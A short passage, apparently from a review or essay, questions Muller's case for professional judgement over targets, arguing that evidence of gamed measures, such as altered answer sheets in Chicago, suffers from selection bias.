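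Muller's preference for professional judgement also needs to be compared with what happened before the targets, when English doctors and managers used their judgement for decades while patients waited more than a year for operations. His book draws heavily on failures, which can show what goes wrong but not how often. Much of the research has the same limitation, since people looked for altered answer sheets in Chicago and missed appointments in Bristol because they already suspected something. A fair estimate of how often rewarded measures fail would have to start with a list of such measures drawn up before anyone knew how they had turned out.
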